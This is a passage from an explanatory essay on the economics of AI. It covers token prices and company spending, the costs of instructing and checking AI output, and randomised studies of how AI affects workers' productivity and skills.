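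Researchers disagree about whether high running costs will last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress in AI comes from letting models write longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for longer outputs every time somebody uses the model. Epoch AI replies that new abilities are expensive when they first appear but soon get cheaper. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell less sharply than the number of tokens, to about a third in eight months.

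Epoch AI's example is good evidence that any given task gets cheaper to run, but it does not show that companies will spend less, since they may keep moving on to harder tasks. Similarly, on the web, Watkins points out that the price of sending a megabyte collapsed but companies' spending on connections did not, because they went from sending emails to streaming video.

### What companies spent in 2026

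According to figures from the consultancy Bain, reported in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026), the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450 per cent. Half the price for 5.5 times the quantity comes to 2.75 times the spending.

Rogelberg connects this with the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Demand was so elastic that a lower price increased total spending. Lower prices can explain only part of the rise in AI spending. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000 times as many, while the average price per token fell by about two fifths. Most of that growth must have come from better models,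 new kinds of use such as agents, and new customers.

Uber is the best-known case. It encouraged its staff to use AI as much as possible and ranked software engineers on leaderboards by how much they used it. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had used up its AI budget for the year in four months. According to Watkins, 5,000 engineers were using a programming agent, at a cost of $500 to $2,000 each per month, or $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total. In May the company's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the spending with more useful features for customers.

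On 5 August, Naga reported that Uber's cost per token had fallen while the number of employees using the most advanced tools had quadrupled. The company had made better use of caching, changed the default model in its tools, and shown engineers the hourly cost of their usage. Naga said Uber had not restricted access. Naga did not say whether Uber's total use of computing had risen or fallen, so its total bill may still have risen.

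Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, said in April 2026 that computing cost his team far more than its employees did, as reported in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*. Catanzaro's team develops AI, so its computing bill probably includes experiments and training that an ordinary company would never pay for.

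Such spending is unusual, according to figures from Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and expense software to businesses. Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, reports that the top 1 per cent of American firms by AI adoption spent $7,500 per employee in June 2026. The top 10 per cent spent about $611 and the median firm $11.38, less than the price of many single subscriptions. Even in the top group, AI cost less than half as much per employee as a software engineer, who is paid roughly $16,000 a month. But the group's spending per employee had risen by 14.1 per cent in one month, and at that rate it would pass $16,000 in about six months.

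### Has AI ended the era of zero marginal cost?

Rising bills are the main reason to doubt that an AI answer will ever be as cheap to supply as a web page. In "2025 AI & Semiconductor Outlook", O'Laughlin claims that marginal costs are back, based on the belief that money is the only practical limit to improving models. Internet firms could gather as many users as possible, confident that profits would follow, but an AI firm that does this pays for more computing whenever its users ask for more.

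A small example illustrates the opportunity cost that Thompson stresses in Stratechery. Suppose a chip produces two million tokens an hour and uses ten cents of electricity in that time. If the chip would otherwise be idle, a million tokens cost five cents. If another customer would pay $4 for the hour, using the chip for anyone else means giving up that $4, so a million tokens cost $2. If that customer offers $8 instead, the cost doubles to $4 per million tokens, although the chip and its electricity use have not changed.

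On this view, the cost of serving free users differs between companies. OpenAI's many ChatGPT users take up chips that business customers would pay to use. Meta has no cloud computing business, so it gives up less by serving consumers. Thompson also suggests that Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 partly because chips were scarce, although the company's stated reason was that the model was dangerously good at finding security flaws. Subscribers on flat monthly fees would have used scarce chips without paying more.

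O'Laughlin and Thompson agree that AI is expensive to supply now, but disagree about what will happen once chips become plentiful. If O'Laughlin is right, AI will never be as cheap to supply as the web, because better answers will keep requiring more computing. Thompson's argument implies that it could become as cheap once models are good enough for most purposes and there are enough chips to meet demand. It would then make sense to give answers away to attract users, as Google did with search. But Thompson wrote in April 2026 that this future "feels further away than ever".

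Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, even though the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Thompson's account better describes how a company with a fixed stock of chips behaves from week to week. Over a few years, though, a firm that expects twice as much use has to buy or rent more chips, so its computing costs grow with the number of answers, as O'Laughlin says. Chips are a fixed cost for a cloud company that has bought them, but an AI company that rents them pays more whenever it needs more.

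Under either explanation, one customer's use of AI can raise the price for everyone else. Axios reports that Anthropic changed its pricing in response to a spike in demand.

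## What a finished piece of work costs once instructions and checking are counted

A firm that got its tokens free would still have to pay the people who tell the model what to do and check what it produces. For much office work, these people cost far more than the model. The cost of one accepted result, meaning one that somebody is willing to use, is:

cost = fee + wage × (instructing time + checking time) + chance of failure × cost of redoing the work + expected loss from uncaught errors

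The fee is what the seller charges for running the model. Instructing time covers writing the request and gathering any background the model needs. Checking time is the time a person spends deciding whether the draft is good enough. A failure is a draft that the checker rejects, and the cost of redoing it is what the firm spends to get the work done another way. The last term covers faulty drafts that the checker accepts, and equals the chance of such an error multiplied by the loss it causes.

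Suppose a task takes a person one hour at $60. The AI fee is 50 cents, five minutes of instructing cost $5, and ten minutes of checking cost $10. One draft in five is so poor that the person has to do the whole task by hand, which adds a fifth of $60, or $12, to the average. The average total with AI is $27.50, leaving aside uncaught errors.

| | By hand | With AI | With a free model | With a quicker check and fewer failures |
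| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee | – | $0.50 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Instructing | – | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Checking | – | $10.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| Redoing failures | – | $12.00 | $12.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $60.00 | $27.50 | $27.00 | $11.50 |

Making the model free would save only another 50 cents, while cutting the check to three minutes and the failure rate to one in twenty would save $16. Casado and Wang's figure of a tenth of a cent per picture covers only the first row of the table.

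The fee can be larger. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per programming task at its most intensive setting. A fee of that size would bring the total in the example to $34.09, and falling token prices would then matter much more.

### What expert review did to a 474-fold saving

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) puts prices on most of these terms. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, collected tasks, such as drawing up a music tour's accounts, from professionals in 44 occupations. Other experts then compared unlabelled work from the models and the professionals.

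On 220 of these tasks, the professionals took 404 minutes on average, which cost $361. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, 474 times less. But experts preferred GPT-5's version only 39 per cent of the time, and reviewing a draft took them 109 minutes, which cost $86. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that a professional tries the model once, reviews the draft, and does the task by hand unless the draft is better than a human's. The average cost is then 76 cents for the model, $86 for the review and 61 per cent of $361 for the tasks redone by hand. That comes to about $307, which reduces the saving from 474-fold to 1.18-fold.

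The same calculation for the other models gives these averages:

| Model | Drafts preferred to the professional's (%) | Fee | Total with review and redoing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | $0.07 | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | $0.29 | $342 |
| o3 | 35.2 | $0.75 | $321 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | $0.76 | $307 |

GPT-4o had the lowest fee but the highest total cost, at $402. That was more than the cost of doing the work without AI, because the professional nearly always reviewed the output and then did the task anyway. GPT-5's fee was about eleven times higher, but its total cost was $95 lower.

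Some of the assumptions are unfavorable to the models. When experts re-examined a sample of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", so a busy firm might have used many of them. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reviewing the professional's work, although a supervisor would often review it. If the professional keeps asking GPT-5 for new drafts until one is good enough, the saving grows to 1.63-fold.

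Leaving out the time spent writing instructions favours the models, because each task came with a full brief that somebody had to write. When the researchers shortened the briefs to an average of 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had difficulty inferring the missing context. An employee who spends less time on instructions may therefore lose the time saved to failed drafts.

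Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval, counting ties as well as wins. If a tie is good enough to use and a review still takes 109 minutes, the cost of a task falls to about $141 plus the fee, roughly two fifths of the cost by hand. Part of the drop comes from counting ties, which the 2025 calculation did not do. Most of the total is now the $86 review, which would still be needed even if the model never failed, so the saving could not exceed about 4.2-fold unless checking became quicker.

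Checking can probably become quicker. The 109 minutes come from the first time an expert graded a given task, whereas someone who set the task already knows what the answer should contain.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded times for experts who did the GDPval tasks with AI. They took about 23 per cent less time than experts working without it, counting time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That makes them about 1.3 times as fast, close to what Patwardhan and colleagues had calculated for GPT-5. Their work was probably better too, since an AI model working alone matched the AI-assisted work only about half as often as it matched the unassisted work.

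Zeinali and colleagues estimate that the model GLM 5.2 produces $74.19 worth of work per task for about $1.92 in computing. They value a draft at the expert's wages if an automated judge finds it at least as good as the expert's version, and at nothing otherwise. A firm has no expert's version to compare with, so it would have to pay someone to find out which drafts were good.

### What workers say about checking

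Some workers also say that checking AI's output limits what they gain from it. In June 2026, the European Central Bank asked employees and self-employed people about AI at work in its Consumer Expectations Survey, which Meyer (2026) discusses in *AI, jobs and prices* on the bank's blog. Among those who used AI, 56 per cent said they completed more work and 47 per cent said the quality of their work improved, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*. Users who saw no rise in output gave the extra time spent on review as their main reason. Others said that AI did not suit their work or that they found the process hard to control.

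These are workers' own impressions, and the survey did not ask how many minutes they spent checking. Many users still save time overall. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by the bank, in which the median user saves three hours a week. A worker would save that much on five or six tasks like the one-hour task in the example.

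### Mistakes that nobody catches

The $27.50 in the example leaves out mistakes that get past the checker. Suppose one accepted result in 200 contains such a mistake when AI writes the draft, and one in 1,000 when a person does the whole task. If a mistake costs $100 to fix, mistakes add an average of 50 cents per result to the cost of using AI and 10 cents to the cost of working by hand, and AI remains far cheaper. If a mistake costs $10,000, perhaps because a client sues, they add $50 and $10, so using AI costs $77.50 and working by hand costs $70. The two methods cost the same when a mistake costs $8,125.

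These error rates are invented. If AI makes fewer serious mistakes on a task than a tired employee does, a large liability for mistakes is a reason to use AI.

The size of the loss also determines how much checking is worth paying for. Going back from the three-minute check to the ten-minute one costs another $7. If a missed mistake loses $10,000, the longer check pays for itself by catching one more mistake in about every 1,400 drafts, but if the loss is $100, it has to catch one more in about every 14.

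In GDPval, experts rated roughly 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61 per cent of its comparisons, so this comes to no more than about one draft in 55. A firm that used every draft unchecked would save about $360 per task, but at that rate it would lose the whole saving if a catastrophe cost more than about $20,000, assuming that its professionals never caused one themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues leave such losses out of their calculations but acknowledge that they can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

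### Which work is cheap to check

Software is often cheap to check because programmers can write tests, small programs that run the new code on examples and compare the results with the right answers. Tests may take hours to write, but they run in seconds at almost no cost. They cover only the cases somebody thought of, so people still read important code, and some companies now have more of it than their reviewers can handle.

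Mathematics has an even stronger form of automatic checking. A computer can check every step of a proof, however long, if a mathematician or a model writes it in a language designed for such checking. A person still has to confirm that the theorem as written is the one they wanted to prove, but this usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

Advice has no such test. If the baker asks a model whether to open a second shop, she can check the rents and the arithmetic in its answer fairly quickly. But to check the recommendation, she would have to think through her customers, her competitors and her appetite for risk, which is most of the work she hoped to avoid. Waiting to see how the decision turns out won't show whether the advice was sound either, because luck also affects the result. Business strategy is hard to check for the same reasons. A contract falls in between, since a lawyer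 can look up every law it cites but still has to judge how a court would read an unusual clause.

An article on the web needs checking only once, so an hour of an editor's time spread over a million readers costs a tiny fraction of a cent per reader. Each new answer from a model needs another ten minutes of checking, which makes checking a marginal cost rather than a fixed one.

AI comes closest to the economics of the web when one checked result serves many people. If a firm asks a model to write a standard contract for 5,000 customers, a lawyer can spend a whole day checking it and add very little to the cost of each copy. AI is furthest from those economics in work that somebody needs only once, such as advice on a particular client's tax return.

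The time a user spends checking AI output is only part of the cost of checking it. At the bank Morgan Stanley, the Debrief tool turns a client meeting into a summary and a draft email within seconds, which used to take an adviser thirty minutes. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, point out that Debrief relies on systems for handling regulated data, procedures for controlling model risk, and specialists who oversee it. They argue that treating AI as simply a cheaper input misses this work, which moves from the user to other parts of the organisation. Much of it is a fixed cost. If oversight costs $200,000 a year, it adds 20 cents to each result for a bank that produces a million a year and $20 for a small firm that produces 10,000.

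### How far better models and automatic checks could lower the cost

The cost of failures has already fallen, as the rise in GDPval scores shows. It may keep falling, and checking may get cheaper too. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Progress is slower on some professional work. On a test covering 55 professional fields, Astra scored 59.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

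Models can also check some of their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its finished documents into images and inspect the images before handing over the documents. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent. Experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

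Judging the content is harder, but machines are almost as good as people at choosing between two drafts. An automated grader that OpenAI trained for GDPval agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. A firm could reasonably use such a grader to pick the better of two slide decks. But spotting one wrong dose in a good draft is a different skill, and the shared blind spots that worry Catalini, Hui and Wu would do most harm there.

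Better models also change whether a check is worth doing. When one draft in five is faulty, a $10 check costs $50 for every fault it finds. At one in twenty it costs $200, and at one in a thousand $10,000. A firm has good reason to stop checking once finding a fault costs more than the harm it would do. Internal emails will reach that point long before high-stakes work such as prescriptions or bridge designs, which people may keep checking for years afterwards.

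Without checking or failures, the example task would cost $5.50, including $5 for the time a person spends explaining what they want.

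## Measured effects on the speed and quality of single tasks

The times for instructing and checking in the last example were invented, but researchers can measure the actual total time. They give AI to some workers at random, withhold it from others, and compare the speed and quality of the two groups' work. Randomizing matters because the keenest or most skilled workers often adopt a new tool first, and they might have outperformed their colleagues without it.

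### The first experiments

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the studies that shaped early expectations. In one of these, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the rollout of an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by an average of 15 per cent. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30 to 34 per cent, while the most experienced gained very little.

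Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. It cut their time by 0.83 standard deviations (a measure of how widely a group's results are spread) and raised the quality of their work by 0.45. If quality follows a bell curve, that gain would lift an average writer above about two thirds of the group. Weaker writers again gained more.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks the model could handle, consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 per cent better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that on a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 per cent less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between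 the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. A consultant who misjudges which side a task is on may confidently hand in a wrong answer.

Peng and colleagues found that developers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, wrote a very basic web server in 56 per cent less time. This exercise is unlike most programming work, and the model's training data probably contains a lot of similar code. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work and found a smaller gain of 26 per cent in completed tasks.

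### METR's two studies of experienced developers

METR tested programmers who already knew their code very well, a group that earlier experiments had largely neglected. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

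Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then allowed or barred AI for each task at random, with equal odds. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded times included corrections developers made after other programmers reviewed their work. These projects have strict reviewers, so developers could not easily save time by submitting worse code.

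Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. On a task that would take an hour without AI, they spent about 71 minutes and thought they had spent 48. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

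Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) point to developers' excessive optimism, unreliable AI output and the complexity of the tasks. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before, although nearly all had used tools such as ChatGPT. The finding applies to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was believable at the time, but much harder to believe with the models available a few months later.

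METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase, and by 4 per cent for the new developers, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

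METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

A study underestimates the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20 per cent. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the study, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, a cut of about 7 per cent. The estimate also falls when the people who gain most from AI refuse to take part.

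METR's study had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. If developers tend to abandon the slowest of these tasks, the average time without AI looks shorter than it is. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. METR concludes that the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, but that it can't tell from the data by how much.

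*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analysed the same data and found some support for this. The speedup was 6 per cent across all tasks but 12 per cent on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which they were most tempted to hold back.

### Coding agents in everyday use

The largest study of newer tools comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, counted merged pull requests, which are changes to a program that have passed review and become part of it. They compared the output of engineers who were using an agent in the week of 5 January with a forecast of the same engineers' output without one. The forecast drew on 15 months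 of earlier records and the output of colleagues who never used either agent.

Agent users merged 24 per cent more changes than the forecast, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 per cent. The gain was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April, but the difference could be due to chance. Microsoft's engineers had already used Copilot inside their code editors for years, so the 24 per cent is in addition to any gain from that.

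These engineers were not randomly assigned to use agents, and the early adopters may have had a busy spring for other reasons. Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 and found almost no effect. This supports the method but doesn't rule out the influence of something else that happened in January. They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15 per cent more changes in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50 per cent more when they used it on five days or more. Part of that difference may arise because engineers have more reason to use an agent in weeks with a lot of straightforward coding.

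Merged changes are also a crude measure of output, because five small changes count for more than one large one. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they disclose this interest. One of those tools is Copilot CLI, whose users gained about twice as much as Claude Code's.

A study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found a larger increase. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz that Cursor itself published, reports that companies using Cursor merged 39 per cent more changes after its agent became the default. The share of changes that programmers later undid did not change significantly.

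Results for open-source software were more mixed. Agarwal and colleagues studied 568 projects that adopted coding agents, mostly between April and June 2025, and matched them with similar projects that had not. Where agents were the first visible AI tool, the number of saved changes rose by 36 per cent. Where programmers already used AI in their editors, it rose by only 4 per cent, an increase that may be due to chance. In both groups the code became about 35 per cent more complex by a standard measure of how hard it is to follow. Programmers may therefore spend some of the time they save in writing code on understanding and repairing it later.

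Microsoft's engineers gained from agents even though they had used earlier tools, while the second group of open-source projects did not gain. Microsoft introduced agents more than half a year after most of those projects did, and the engineers who gained had chosen to use agents. Agarwal and colleagues also measured the output of whole projects, where a change counts only after volunteers have reviewed it.

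*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity published between 2022 and 2025. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure was clearly different from zero. Results from short, self-contained exercises seem to overstate what programmers gain in real projects.

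Maier and colleagues also found no rise in the average over time and suggest that better models may not drive productivity. The evidence for this is thin because they tracked a running average of all studies to date, which changes slowly even when new results differ from old ones, and because most of the studies tested tools that complete code or answer questions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found no earlier study in the economics literature that separated agents from chat.

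To put the results for programmers on a common scale, the table converts the timed trials' results into changes in output per hour. A 50 per cent cut in time per task, for example, is a 100 per cent rise in output. The company studies measured output directly, by counting completed tasks or merged changes per person.

| Study | Tools | Work | Change in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | One set exercise | +126% |
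| Cui and colleagues | A coding assistant | Ordinary work at large firms | +26% |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor and chatbots, early 2025 | Developers' own mature projects | −16% |
| METR, returning developers | Mainly agents, late 2025 | Developers' own projects | +22% |
| METR, new developers | Mainly agents, late 2025 | Developers' own projects | +4% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Agents, early 2026 | Ordinary work at Microsoft | +24% |

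### Work outside software

The largest recent field experiment on other work took place at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

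Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9 per cent but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1 per cent. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat, so there was little time to save. Agents also used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have shortened chats by 4.1 per cent, still much less than the 15 per cent gain in output that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in longer, more technical conversations.

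Customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which had happened after 38 per cent of chats. A company that looked only at ratings would therefore have overestimated the assistant's value.

Results from legal work are more encouraging. When someone ignores a lawsuit over a debt, a court can rule for the creditor by default, and an official has to check that the creditor's papers justify the ruling. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which reviewers with AI were both faster and more accurate. Earlier legal experiments had mostly found gains only in speed. In one, with 206 law students, software that highlighted the relevant passages of a complaint cut reading time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries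 alone saved no time. A reader given only a summary must either trust it or check it against the whole document.

### Novices and experts

The early studies suggested that AI helps the weakest workers most, but they compared people in the same occupation, whom employers had already selected for similar abilities. Cruces and colleagues looked for the same effect between people with different levels of education. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to reply to an email from an imaginary boss, using a report to explain what had gone wrong in a business and propose a remedy. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

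Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the difference fell to 0.139, closing about three quarters of the gap. Less educated participants with AI did far better than more educated participants without it. Most people in both groups asked the assistant to draft the reply, but the more educated gave it more detailed instructions and were less likely to paste its answer unchanged. The task required no knowledge of a particular firm or industry, and the gap might be larger in jobs that require such knowledge.

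At Alibaba, the weakest agents also gained most, but the best fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back with the same problem. Agents there handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used AI, they spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that already worked well. Everyone in the experiment was fairly new, so it didn't measure the effect on agents with many years of experience.

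In other settings, the strongest performers gain most. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which mainly the experienced ones gained. They also cite an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from an AI. Average revenues and profits did not change, but businesses that had been doing well improved and those that had been doing badly got worse. The weaker businesses may have declined because their owners couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones and acted on both.

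These results make sense if AI supplies knowledge that novices lack but leaves them to decide what to use. A novice support worker who receives a correct reply can send it as it is, but a novice who receives a flawed plan may not notice the flaw. AI agents may shift the benefits further towards experts, because the user has to divide up a large job and judge the result. Schulz reports that junior developers are more likely to accept code that Cursor suggests as they type, while senior developers are more likely to accept code from its agent. At Microsoft, however, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more from agents than mid-level engineers did, so experience in a job is only a rough guide to who benefits.

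Skill at using AI also matters. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Their grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained. Participants who were good at questioning the model and checking its answers gained a great deal, while the rest gained little or did worse. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts made their results more equal.

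### Why people misjudge their own gains

Workers report much larger gains in surveys than researchers measure in experiments. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they did tasks three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answer was that it had risen to 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the wording of the question.

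Gains in speed and gains in value differ because people choose different tasks when AI makes some tasks faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data, which the researcher might not have built without AI. In that case, if the display takes one hour instead of ten, comparing the two times suggests a saving of nine hours, although the researcher actually spent an extra hour.

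People also misremember how much AI helped them. The survey's respondents recalled that in March 2025 AI was already raising the value of their work by 30 per cent. At that time, the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. METR's staff, who know about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the increase in value.

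Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that executives in a survey of American firms perceived larger productivity gains than were measured.

### What happens to skill when the AI is taken away

After the business task in Argentina, all participants answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations. Among people who had relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent longer on the task scored about two thirds of a standard deviation higher on these questions than those who rushed, although their original answers had been equally good. The questions came immediately after the task and concerned the same problem, so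 the scores are weak evidence of lasting skill.

Other experiments have found clear harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found, in trials with 1,222 people, that AI improved results in mathematics and reading at first. Once it was taken away, participants did worse and gave up more readily than people who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people scored higher with AI than they did alone afterwards. An employer who judges trainees by work they did with AI could therefore overestimate what they can do alone.

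*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several such experiments. Shen and Tamkin asked software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI did not finish significantly sooner, and they scored 17 per cent lower in a later quiz. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to an assistant raised scores in a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and that most of the gain remained a week later.

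The way people used the AI may explain the difference. In both studies, participants who asked it to explain things kept what they had learned, while those who had it do the work did not. Participants chose their own approach, however, so the more motivated may have asked for more explanations. An experiment in school mathematics avoids this problem because the researchers decided which kind of help pupils received. Yao reports that an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised pupils' practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades and did not lower exam results.

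There is less evidence from people at work. When the assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied broke down, support agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before it was introduced, so they had probably learned something from it. In colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found potentially precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI came into use and 22.4 per cent afterwards, though other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the fall.

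An experiment with junior and senior patent lawyers tested their skill three months apart. They drafted and criticised parts of patents, and graders marked the results without knowing who had used AI, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Yao reports that using AI improved the lawyers' drafts. In a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because some had learned from it and others had relied on it instead of practising. Firms that rely on people to check AI's work will need those who learn from using it.

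### How quickly the results age

By the time a study's results appear, users have often replaced the tools it tested. Ni and colleagues' paper is dated November 2026, but the experiment ended in February 2024. The task that GPT-4 failed in the consultants' experiment may be easy for a current model, and the slowdown in METR's first trial had probably become a speedup within a year.

Findings about people are likely to last longer. Developers may go on overestimating how much time AI saves them, even when it does save time, and a pupil who copies an answer from a better model still misses the practice. Consultants will also keep making mistakes on tasks a model can't do well, though there should be fewer such tasks.

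Better AI tools also make experiments harder to run. As AI saves more time, researchers must pay people more to work without it, and those who benefit most become more likely to refuse. METR is considering shorter studies with higher pay, fixed tasks that participants cannot choose, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would make recruitment even harder because some participants would have to give up AI altogether.

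## Why large gains on tasks become small gains in output

Most products need several tasks, and AI has made only some of them faster, so a worker who finishes one task in half the time does not double the firm's output. If a baker buys a mixer that kneads ten times as much dough, she can bake more bread only until her oven is full. After that, a faster mixer would not help her bake more.

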